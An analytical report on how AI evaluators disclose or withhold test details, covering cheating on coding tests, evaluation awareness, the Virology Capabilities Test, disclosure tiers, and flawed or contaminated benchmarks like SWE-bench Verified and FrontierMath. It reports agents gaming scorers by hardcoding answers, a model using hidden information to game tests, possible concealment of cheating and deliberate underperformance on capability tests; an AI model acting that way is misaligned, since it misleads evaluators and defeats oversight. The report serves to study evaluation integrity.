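The agents also knew the rule, because their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. But they lacked reliable information about whether and how OpenAI enforced it. METR had no access to the main model involved, so it could not rerun the test with the scoring disclosed. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the uncertainty contributed. METR puts much of the blame on the impossible tasks, and notes that some agents could run for days and that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands at once.

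The opposite worry is that knowing the scoring makes gaming easier. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed METR's tests after obtaining information METR had hidden from it. *EvilGenie* (2025) suggests that gaming also depends heavily on how clear the task is. It tested three commercial coding agents on programming problems and counted how often they wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs. The agents did this one, three and zero times on 145 clear problems, and four, three and two times on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some reasonable solutions.

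Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large, and the ExploitGym agents also cheated when they could not succeed honestly. However, the agents in *EvilGenie* are older, and a model as prone to cheating as GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat on clear problems too.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) studies this temptation more directly. Its agents improve a machine-learning program and can check their score on a public test set as often as they like. The test data include the correct answers, which the instructions forbid the agents to use except through the scoring program. In one of two conditions, the prompt asks only for a high score and does not mention cheating. The agents can see their score in both conditions, so the design is better suited to measuring the effect of the instructions than that of hiding the score.

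Developers can tell a model part of how it will be scored without revealing everything. The model needs instructions that state what counts as a solution and which methods are off limits, or it may fail because it misunderstood the task. Developers can withhold the hidden test cases, the answers and the scorer's code, which would let the model get a high score without doing the task. METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a clear rule may also reduce cheating.

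For tests like ExploitGym, fixing the tasks would probably help more than changing what the agents know about the scorer. If the designers cannot tell which tasks are impossible, they could give credit for correctly showing that a task cannot be done, so that an agent given an impossible task has an honest way to succeed.

### Whether publishing a test makes models recognize it

Publishing a scenario might also increase evaluation awareness in later models. To check this, researchers need a way to measure that awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods. Researchers can ask the model whether it is being tested, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or analyze its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works.

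The first two methods can point in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's results for two Anthropic models:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer that published only the second row would seem to show a large fall in awareness. The rate of unprompted remarks is better treated as a minimum estimate of awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks in its tests, and says that models are probably sometimes aware without mentioning it.

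Analyzing a model's activations might reveal this silent awareness, but the methods are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting from the model's activations whether the sign would appear, and none worked consistently.

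Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes the results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given the opportunity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator could not trust the results.

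The effect may be different in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a model's behavior depends on what it believes about a test, and links the belief that the test measures capabilities to greater compliance. That would give testers a better view of the model's abilities. The danger is that a model recognizes a capability test and underperforms on purpose. The overall rate at which models recognize tests is therefore little help in determining which way a score is biased.

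It is much less clear that publishing tests makes models more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) links this awareness to model size, so larger models might recognize more tests even if nobody published any. Newer models are often both larger and trained on more text about testing, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

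The section-sign model's results suggest that the look of an exam question matters more than whether a test has been published. Without any added instructions, the model marked 91% of its answers on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, but none on HarmBench or StrongREJECT, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. All three tests are public. This is weak, indirect evidence, because Donnelly and colleagues had trained the model to react to tests and did not set out to study the effect of publication.

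There is better evidence that publishing a test can change how models behave on it. The forum post *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke safety rules more often on the exact wording of a published test prompt, and on prompts of similar meaning and length. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes a similar rise in violations for other models, including Mistral 3 and Claude Haiku 3. If the models had recognized the prompt as a test and behaved well for the testers, violations should have become rarer. The results therefore fit training data contamination better than test awareness. They also made the models look less safe than they were on other wordings.

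To show that publishing a scenario makes models more likely to recognize it as a test, researchers would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the published scenario. A cheaper option is to write two equally realistic scenarios, publish one, and see whether later models recognize it more often than the other. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses a related approach to separate the effect of a task from that of its setting. AISI takes real coding work by its staff, runs summaries of the same tasks through its testing software, and compares how readily models identify each version as a test. Adding a published and an unpublished version of each scenario would let researchers use this design to measure the effect of publication.

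Until there are results of this kind, developers can reasonably keep a reusable scenario private for fear of making models more aware that they are being tested. That fear is a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts or how cheating was treated, since neither makes a scenario easier to recognize.

### Telling the public without telling the model

A developer can tell the public how it scored a test without telling the model being tested. A model report normally comes out after the tests are over, so it can't affect the scores it contains. It could affect later tests, though, because a future model may train on the report or look it up during a run. The ExploitGym agents used the published paper during a test, which shows that a document written for researchers can influence a model while it is being tested.

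The harm depends on what the later model learns. If it learns that METR counts cheating as failure, it has less reason to cheat openly but may have more reason to hide the cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved overtly enough for people to notice, and would worry more about catastrophic misbehavior if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Readers can therefore conclude little from a low rate of cheating unless they know how hard the testers looked for it.

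Testers can explain how they checked for cheating without giving a future model much help. They could publish how many runs they checked, whether people or programs checked them, and how many they marked as cheating. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR compared the model's cheating rate with that of other models but did not give the rate itself. The exact signs that testers look for are more sensitive, since a model could learn to avoid them, so it is better to share those with an outside reviewer than to publish them.

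Developers should also report at least an outline of the instructions they gave the model. If the wording affects how often models cheat, two developers could get different scores with the same model, tasks and scoring rule.

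## The Virology Capabilities Test and the case for withholding questions

With biological tests, developers also have to consider that the questions themselves might help someone make a weapon. SecureBio has published a great deal about its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the test whose answer format confused the comparison of o3 with o1, but it shares the full set of questions only with a limited group.

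### What the test measures

VCT measures whether a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. Much of the knowledge needed is tacit. Researchers pick it up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and rarely write it down. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says that the test covers methods with beneficial and harmful uses, and closely related methods. It leaves out general cell and molecular biology, and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

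SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate research experience and averaged nearly six. They wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio puts the number of contributors at 68, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives 57. The test seems to have shrunk since then, because Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions, 172 of which need an image.

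SecureBio's recommended format gives credit only for finding all the correct options, which lowers human scores too. Someone who judges each of five options correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 24% of the questions right (0.75 to the fifth power).

That helps explain the low human baseline. SecureBio gave each expert questions matched to their specialties, and the experts averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, but they worked alone. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has since funded SecureBio to compare models with a group of experts working together.

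| Who took the test | Score | Percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | about 61% | not published |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. The 2026 score comes from an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biological filters off, and SecureBio excluded any questions the model refused. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer using shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its score.

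These results do not mean that a model is a better virologist than 94% of virologists. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on, and SecureBio interprets the scores as showing that models are surprisingly good at finding the consensus and individual experts surprisingly bad at it. The test also covers only single exchanges, while a real project involves many, as Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

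### Who can see the questions

The public can read how SecureBio built the test, see a sample question and look up models' scores on SecureBio's dashboard. The full set of questions is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum supported the test's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies.

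SecureBio planned from the start to restrict access to the test. In an FAQ for question writers, for what appears to be the same project, it told them the test would not be open access. It also barred them from drafting questions with language models, to keep the material out of training data.

SecureBio now has stricter rules for its tests generally. For each test, it keeps a held-out set of questions that it shares with nobody, and it adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make leaked questions easier to find. When it runs a private test on a developer's behalf, it does not give the developer the solutions, and it reports only overall scores so that the developer cannot train its model for particular questions.

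It is less clear how SecureBio vets people who ask for VCT. Some idea of the process comes from a related form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, for requesting a set of papers used to test ways to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Applicants must name their institutions and collaborators, which creates a record of who has the data, and agree not to pass it on. According to the form, applicants should send an email if the dataset has not arrived within 24 hours, which is not long to check whether they are who they claim to be.

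### Three premises for withholding

The argument for keeping VCT's questions off the open internet has three premises: the questions contain hazardous knowledge or point to it, publishing them would give attackers access to them, and outsiders can understand the results from a summary. If all three are true, publishing the questions would increase the danger and do very little to help outsiders understand the results.

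One objection to the first premise is that much of the content is already in the scientific literature. SecureBio partly agrees, describing every technique in the test as a standard method that researchers use daily for beneficial work. But it kept only questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the web, so the objection applies much more to the techniques than to the answers. AI Frontiers also argues that people outside the field find most of the literature indecipherable. The collection itself is also useful because it shows where working virologists expect a person without experienced guidance to get stuck.

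A newer objection, prompted by the progress of AI models, is that a model that gets 61% on VCT can give an attacker advice about their own experiment, which is more useful than 300 solved problems from other people's experiments. Publishing the questions would therefore add little for an attacker who already has such a model without safeguards. Most people don't have one, since developers block this kind of help, and an answer key checked by experts is more reliable than a model that is right six times out of ten. The first premise seems true for the answers, but the hazard is moderate and will shrink if capable models without safeguards become common.

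The second premise is true of anything posted openly, and AI companies' web crawlers would find the questions too. SecureBio worried early on that models could end up being trained on a test like this. That would contaminate the scores and might also make the models a little better at the work the test covers.

But this premise supports only a ban on anonymous downloads. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Pannu similarly wants legitimate researchers to have access to virus data for training biological models, but not through an anonymous download that nobody can track. Sharing the questions with legitimate researchers is still risky, because any recipient could leak them. If 50 organizations hold the questions and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%.

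The third premise is mostly true for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that xAI added safeguards to its models as a result of the VCT paper. The center helped create the test, so it has an interest in claiming this effect. If the report is right, xAI acted on the published findings even though the full set of questions had not been published.

The premise is weaker for people who want to check the test. SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and only someone with the questions and the right expertise can tell whether the models or the key are right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the British and American AI institutes, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to inspect a test's questions by hand,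 where possible, before choosing it.

Overall scores also make it hard to compare similar models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT. With around 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would give a more precise estimate of the gap. SecureBio could publish this comparison without revealing any questions.

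The argument therefore justifies roughly what SecureBio does now: publishing the method and scores, and sharing the questions with people who can show a need for them. It would not justify withholding the answer format or the human baseline, since neither helps an attacker.

### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests sorts information into three tiers by audience. The first is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, vetted researchers, key vendors and other AI developers. The third is for the few parties responsible for guarding against a model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency. The Forum calls this approach precautionary because information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm.

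| Part of the test | Main audience | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Public in outline, trusted networks in detail | Developers may keep the details of uplift trials fully private |
| Sample item | Public | Only with hazardous details removed |
| Scoring method | Public | Trusted networks for details that specify capabilities useful for misuse |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks | The general approach and hours of effort might be public |
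| Threat model | Trusted networks | Mostly private for the most severe threats |
| Private question set | Developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need it for a decision | Sometimes trusted networks |
| Way to exploit a specific model | Those who need it for a decision | Wider once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months |

Academic researchers can get VCT, so it is available to more people than this table suggests for a private question set. The Forum mentions such exceptions only in a footnote, although it announced VCT's availability itself.

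The tiers don't mention thresholds, and the closest match is the "risk interpretation" of results, which the Forum reserves for trusted networks. The public would learn only the overall level of risk, such as medium or high. This seems too cautious, since a threshold like the one in STREAM's example, based on the scores of science undergraduates, contains no hazardous biology. A developer could follow the Forum's guidelines closely and still do badly on STREAM's criteria for interpretation.

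The Forum's experts disagreed most openly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in the second tier. Its position is not quite consistent. In the table in its brief, the Forum restricts even "high-level" enhancements to trusted networks, but in a footnote it accepts that developers might publish general principles, such as the use of tools.

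Part of this disagreement might disappear if the experts considered different kinds of elicitation separately. On a multiple-choice test like VCT, elicitation may involve little more than the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts, and these details would hardly help an attacker. Instructions for retraining a model to be better at biology are much more dangerous. SecureBio already aims to publish the tools, agent software and settings it uses, except for sensitive information.

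The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who adjust a test during testing record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record could serve both audiences. A developer could publish the number of changes and the total rise in score, and give the full log to a reviewer. If the score was still rising with each change when testing stopped, readers would know that the model's real ability was probably higher.

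The second tier also depends on a working trusted network, which can be difficult to set up. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Researchers and health officials who needed the details, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, would get them separately. But no system existed for deciding who qualified across dozens of countries, or for keeping the details secret once many people had them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and also supported publication,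 unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June. VCT is an easier case because far fewer people need its questions, and nobody needs them urgently to stop an outbreak.

### What readers can infer from silence

Under the Forum's guidelines, the right tier for much of this information depends on the result. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, researchers may publish only general information, such as the level of risk, and keep most of the potentially harmful details private. Sometimes even a general finding may be too sensitive, for instance if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

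The difficulty is that readers can learn something from what a developer leaves out. How much they learn depends on how often the developer is silent after each kind of result:

odds of danger after silence = odds before × (rate of silence after dangerous results ÷ rate of silence after reassuring ones)

Suppose one test in ten finds a dangerous ability, and a developer withholds the details of 80% of dangerous results and 10% of reassuring ones. Out of 100 tests, it would withhold the details of 8 dangerous results and 9 reassuring ones, so a result with no details has about a 47% chance of being dangerous. If the developer instead withheld the details of half its reassuring results, that chance would be only about 15%, up from 10% for all tests. If it withheld details equally often after both kinds of result, readers would learn nothing about the result from the missing details.

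If a developer stays silent only when it finds something dangerous, attackers can also infer the danger from its silence, which creates the attention hazard the developer was trying to avoid. For the question of whether a model is dangerous, developers can largely solve this problem by publishing the overall level of risk every time, as the Forum generally recommends.

Omitting a detail can still reveal where the danger lies. The Forum allows developers to withhold the specific field of biology, or the name of the model, depending on the results. If a developer's last report covered five fields and the new one covers only four, readers will suspect that the fifth produced a worrying result. The developer could avoid this by deciding before testing which details to publish, and keeping to that decision whatever the results.

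SecureBio decides whether material is too hazardous to publish by checking it against an existing set of questions that models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and government. A redaction on those grounds reveals more about the topic than about the score. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor results. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

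Developers and evaluators can also delay disclosure until it is safe. SecureBio waited until OpenAI had fixed the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before disclosing it on December 2, 2026. SecureBio also published the early variant's refusal rate, which was 2.1%. The public learned of the problem less than five weeks after OpenAI did.

The Frontier Model Forum made a more open-ended arrangement for a laboratory uplift trial that it funded with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results, and its review would determine whether and when they were published. An independent board is less likely than a developer to suppress an embarrassing result. But the Forum did not promise to publish even a one-line finding by a fixed date, so outsiders could not have known whether a delay meant a slow review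 or an alarming result.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. They argued that test details are less hazardous when the tests found no such ability, and that outsiders need those details to check the claim.

The second reason is better, because developers often justify releasing a model with weaker safeguards by saying it lacks a dangerous capability. A mistake about the test does less harm when the developer protects the model as though it were dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

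The first reason applies to only some parts of a test. An answer key for a virology test is equally useful to an attacker whether a model scores 10% or 90%. Publishing the elicitation is less risky when it failed to bring out a dangerous ability, although someone else might improve on it. So the argument supports publishing more about the scoring, threshold and elicitation behind a claim of inability, but not publishing the questions.

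Most leading models now come with claims of both kinds. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 as having High biological capabilities but not Critical ones, and Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that a model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Developers could therefore vary how much they disclose within a report, saying less about the tests for the lower level, which they concede the model has reached, and more about the tests for the higher level, which they use to rule out the worse danger. The higher-level tests probably contain more hazardous material, so an independent reviewer with access to the questions would be most valuable there.

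### Canada's default of openness

In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute published guidance that starts from the opposite default. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the government department that houses the institute, advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible and to choose deliberately what to withhold. It lists three kinds of material:

- datasets that contain safety-critical information, such as questions and answers about making weapons
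- findings from adversarial testing that could help an attacker, such as working methods for getting past a model's safeguards
- test questions that could end up in models' training data

Evaluators should always disclose the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. If they can't publish a dataset, they should explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps provide made-up examples.

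The Canadian and Forum guidelines would both keep VCT's questions from the public. The Canadian guidelines would require more detail about scoring, including the formula or code, the instructions for human graders, and the prompt and version of any model that scores answers. They also recommend confidence intervals for almost all tests. For o3's score of 43.8% on 322 questions, the 95% interval would be about 38% to 49%.

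The two defaults matter most for information that neither set of guidelines mentions. A threshold is not on Canada's list of material to withhold, so an evaluator would publish it unless it revealed something dangerous. Under the Forum's approach, someone must first be confident that publishing it is safe, and a cautious developer can always find a reason to doubt that. Canada's default seems better for thresholds, scoring rules and sample sizes, which rarely contain anything hazardous. The Forum's caution is reasonable for the test questions, because nobody can take them back after publication.

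ISED also divides the audience into three groups: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers of the model. Developers may need the most detailed findings so that they can fix their model's weaknesses. But they have the most to gain from knowing the answers to a test, which is why SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests from them. The Forum's tiers do not make this distinction and allow developers to receive private question sets. A better rule would give developers full details of how their model failed but leave the answer key with the evaluator.

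## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a public and a private test compared

SecureBio keeps its virology questions private because they could help an attacker and because publishing them would contaminate later scores. Only the second concern applies to coding and mathematics problems, so they show more directly how publishing a test or keeping it private affects it. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but most problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, are private. In 2026, reviewers found serious errors in both tests.

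### Coding as a measure of autonomy

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of checks, called test cases. One set shows whether the fault is gone, and the other whether the rest of the software still works. The model cannot see the checks and gets credit only if its fix passes all of them.

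OpenAI used the test in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), it was one of several tests for the Medium level of the Model Autonomy risk category, and the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of that level.

Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could deploy any model it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a high coding score served as an early warning. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. In 2026, OpenAI still described tracking coding ability as an important part of the framework.

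SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up selection of problems from an older public test, SWE-bench. The older test's openness at first helped expose its faults, many of which Tao Lin was the first to point out, according to OpenAI. The company then had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the older test's problems. Three of them examined each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3%. GPT-4o scored 16% on the old test and 33.2% on the new one.

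Other researchers also used the public test to develop better agent software. On a shorter version of the test, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. A developer working alone on a private test might have stopped after a score near the bottom of that range and concluded that the model was weak.

### What the 59.4% refers to

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

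OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team confirmed any flaw they reported. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, had serious flaws in the checks or the description:

- In 49 problems, the checks demanded a particular way of writing the fix and rejected others that worked.
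- In 26, the checks covered features that the description did not mention.
- The other seven had various other flaws.

In one of the 49, the checks require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. A correct solution that uses a different name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were the most likely to have flaws. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their checks must accept some working fixes, but they may still reject others or accept incorrect ones.

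Even 16.4% is a large share of flawed problems for a test on which the best models score around 80%. If no model could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%.

Some models did have information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. These problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the total score, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but on one problem the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled when a later version of the software had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the checks required but the description did not ask for.

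OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The company did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so readers cannot correct a score for memorization.

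Flawed checks lower a model's score, and memorized answers raise it. The two faults do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass flawed checks that a better programmer would fail. Flawed checks are the more serious problem for a developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability, since they can make a capable model look safe, while memorized answers are more likely to cause a false alarm.

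OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### A mathematics test that few people could read

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to avoid contamination. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how more than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems that can take an expert hours or days. A program can check the answers, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one correctly. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, to the original Tiers 1–3. It has published 12 problems in total and keeps the rest private.

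The problems were not private from everyone. OpenAI paid for the test, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that it commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch cannot show these to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact extent of OpenAI's access before the 2026 corrections:

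| Set | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Many of the mathematicians did not know about this arrangement when they wrote their problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and did not have it when it launched the test in November 2024. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors. It said in a forum discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One participant replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing.

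In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems with held-out solutions. Outsiders were even less able to check the figure because they could not see either set of problems.

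### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about one in 20 needed correction. But a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had gone through them all, Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

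Chance is very unlikely to explain the early estimate. If 42% of the problems had errors, the probability of finding at most one faulty problem among the 20 that second reviewers checked would be about one in 3,500. Either the reviewers missed most of the errors or the problems Epoch added later had a much higher error rate. Reviewers could easily have missed errors, since solving a problem independently might take days.

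The versions that Epoch replaced dated from February 2025 for Tiers 1–3 and July 2025 for Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The errors therefore affected published scores for about 15 months in Tiers 1–3 and 11 months in Tier 4, and longer for any faulty problems from the November 2024 launch. In January 2026, Epoch had found and fixed faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in a problem's scoring program and the other in a problem's question.

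Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version but that the ranking of the models stayed similar. The similar ranking is reassuring for anyone comparing the models' mathematical ability, but much less so for a developer with a threshold, because an error that lowers every model's score equally can put a dangerous model below the threshold without changing the ranking.

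The size of the effect is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of mostly second-hand figures, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is barely possible, because a score of 35% on the 48 private problems means 17 solved, and Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. To reach 72.5% of the roughly 40 problems that were left, the model would have had to solve all 12 corrected problems and the same 17 again. Different test settings or luck probably contributed.

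Secrecy alone may not explain why FrontierMath's errors lasted so long, because SWE-bench Verified was public and its flaws still lasted 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026. Anyone could look for them, but finding them took a large, organized review by skilled people, and few outsiders have the time or money for one.

Openness mattered more after the audits. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's claim about `get_annotation` can read the problem and its checks, but readers have to trust Epoch on nearly all of the 147 errors. Epoch's announcement is more believable because it had little to gain from saying its own test was badly flawed, but a less candid owner could have quietly fixed the problems or left them in place.

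### How answers get into training data

A test can get into training data as a downloadable file, but also through papers that quote its questions, forum discussions and posted solutions. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the answers were online before the test existed, as the original fixes and the release notes describing them. When OpenAI published the test, it warned that models had probably seen some of it.

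Private tests can leak when they are used, because an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. For data security, Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks. This is possible only for models that companies other than the developer can host.

Canary strings like SecureBio's let developers find and remove test files before training. They also help detect leaks afterwards, because a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on a file containing it. But canaries keep files out of training data only if developers filter for them, and canaries in the SWE-bench files would not have kept out the original fixes on GitHub. A forum post that paraphrases a question will not include the string either, so a model that cannot reproduce it may still have learned the answers.

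Held-out sets provide better evidence. If a developer had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on those than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% and 50%.

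These results give no clear sign that OpenAI trained on the problems, though they cannot rule it out. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally difficult, and the Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out problems there may be easier. All these scores also come from the version with the errors. An evaluator needs a large, randomly chosen held-out set to detect contamination.

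Another remedy is to write new questions for every round of testing. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a test of previously unseen problems. A model can't have memorized the answers to new questions, but they are expensive to write, so there tend to be few of them. A score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. If the score is higher the following year, it is also hard to tell whether the model is better or the questions are easier.

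Epoch's newest test uses problems that nobody had solved, from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. As of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 problems that people or models had since solved, and no model it had tested had training data recent enough to include a solution. Epoch links to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the test does not depend on an answer key that might be wrong. The problems can be public until someone solves them. This approach suits mathematics unusually well because a computer can verify an answer that nobody knew beforehand, whereas verifying an answer about how to make a virus more dangerous would require doing the experiment.

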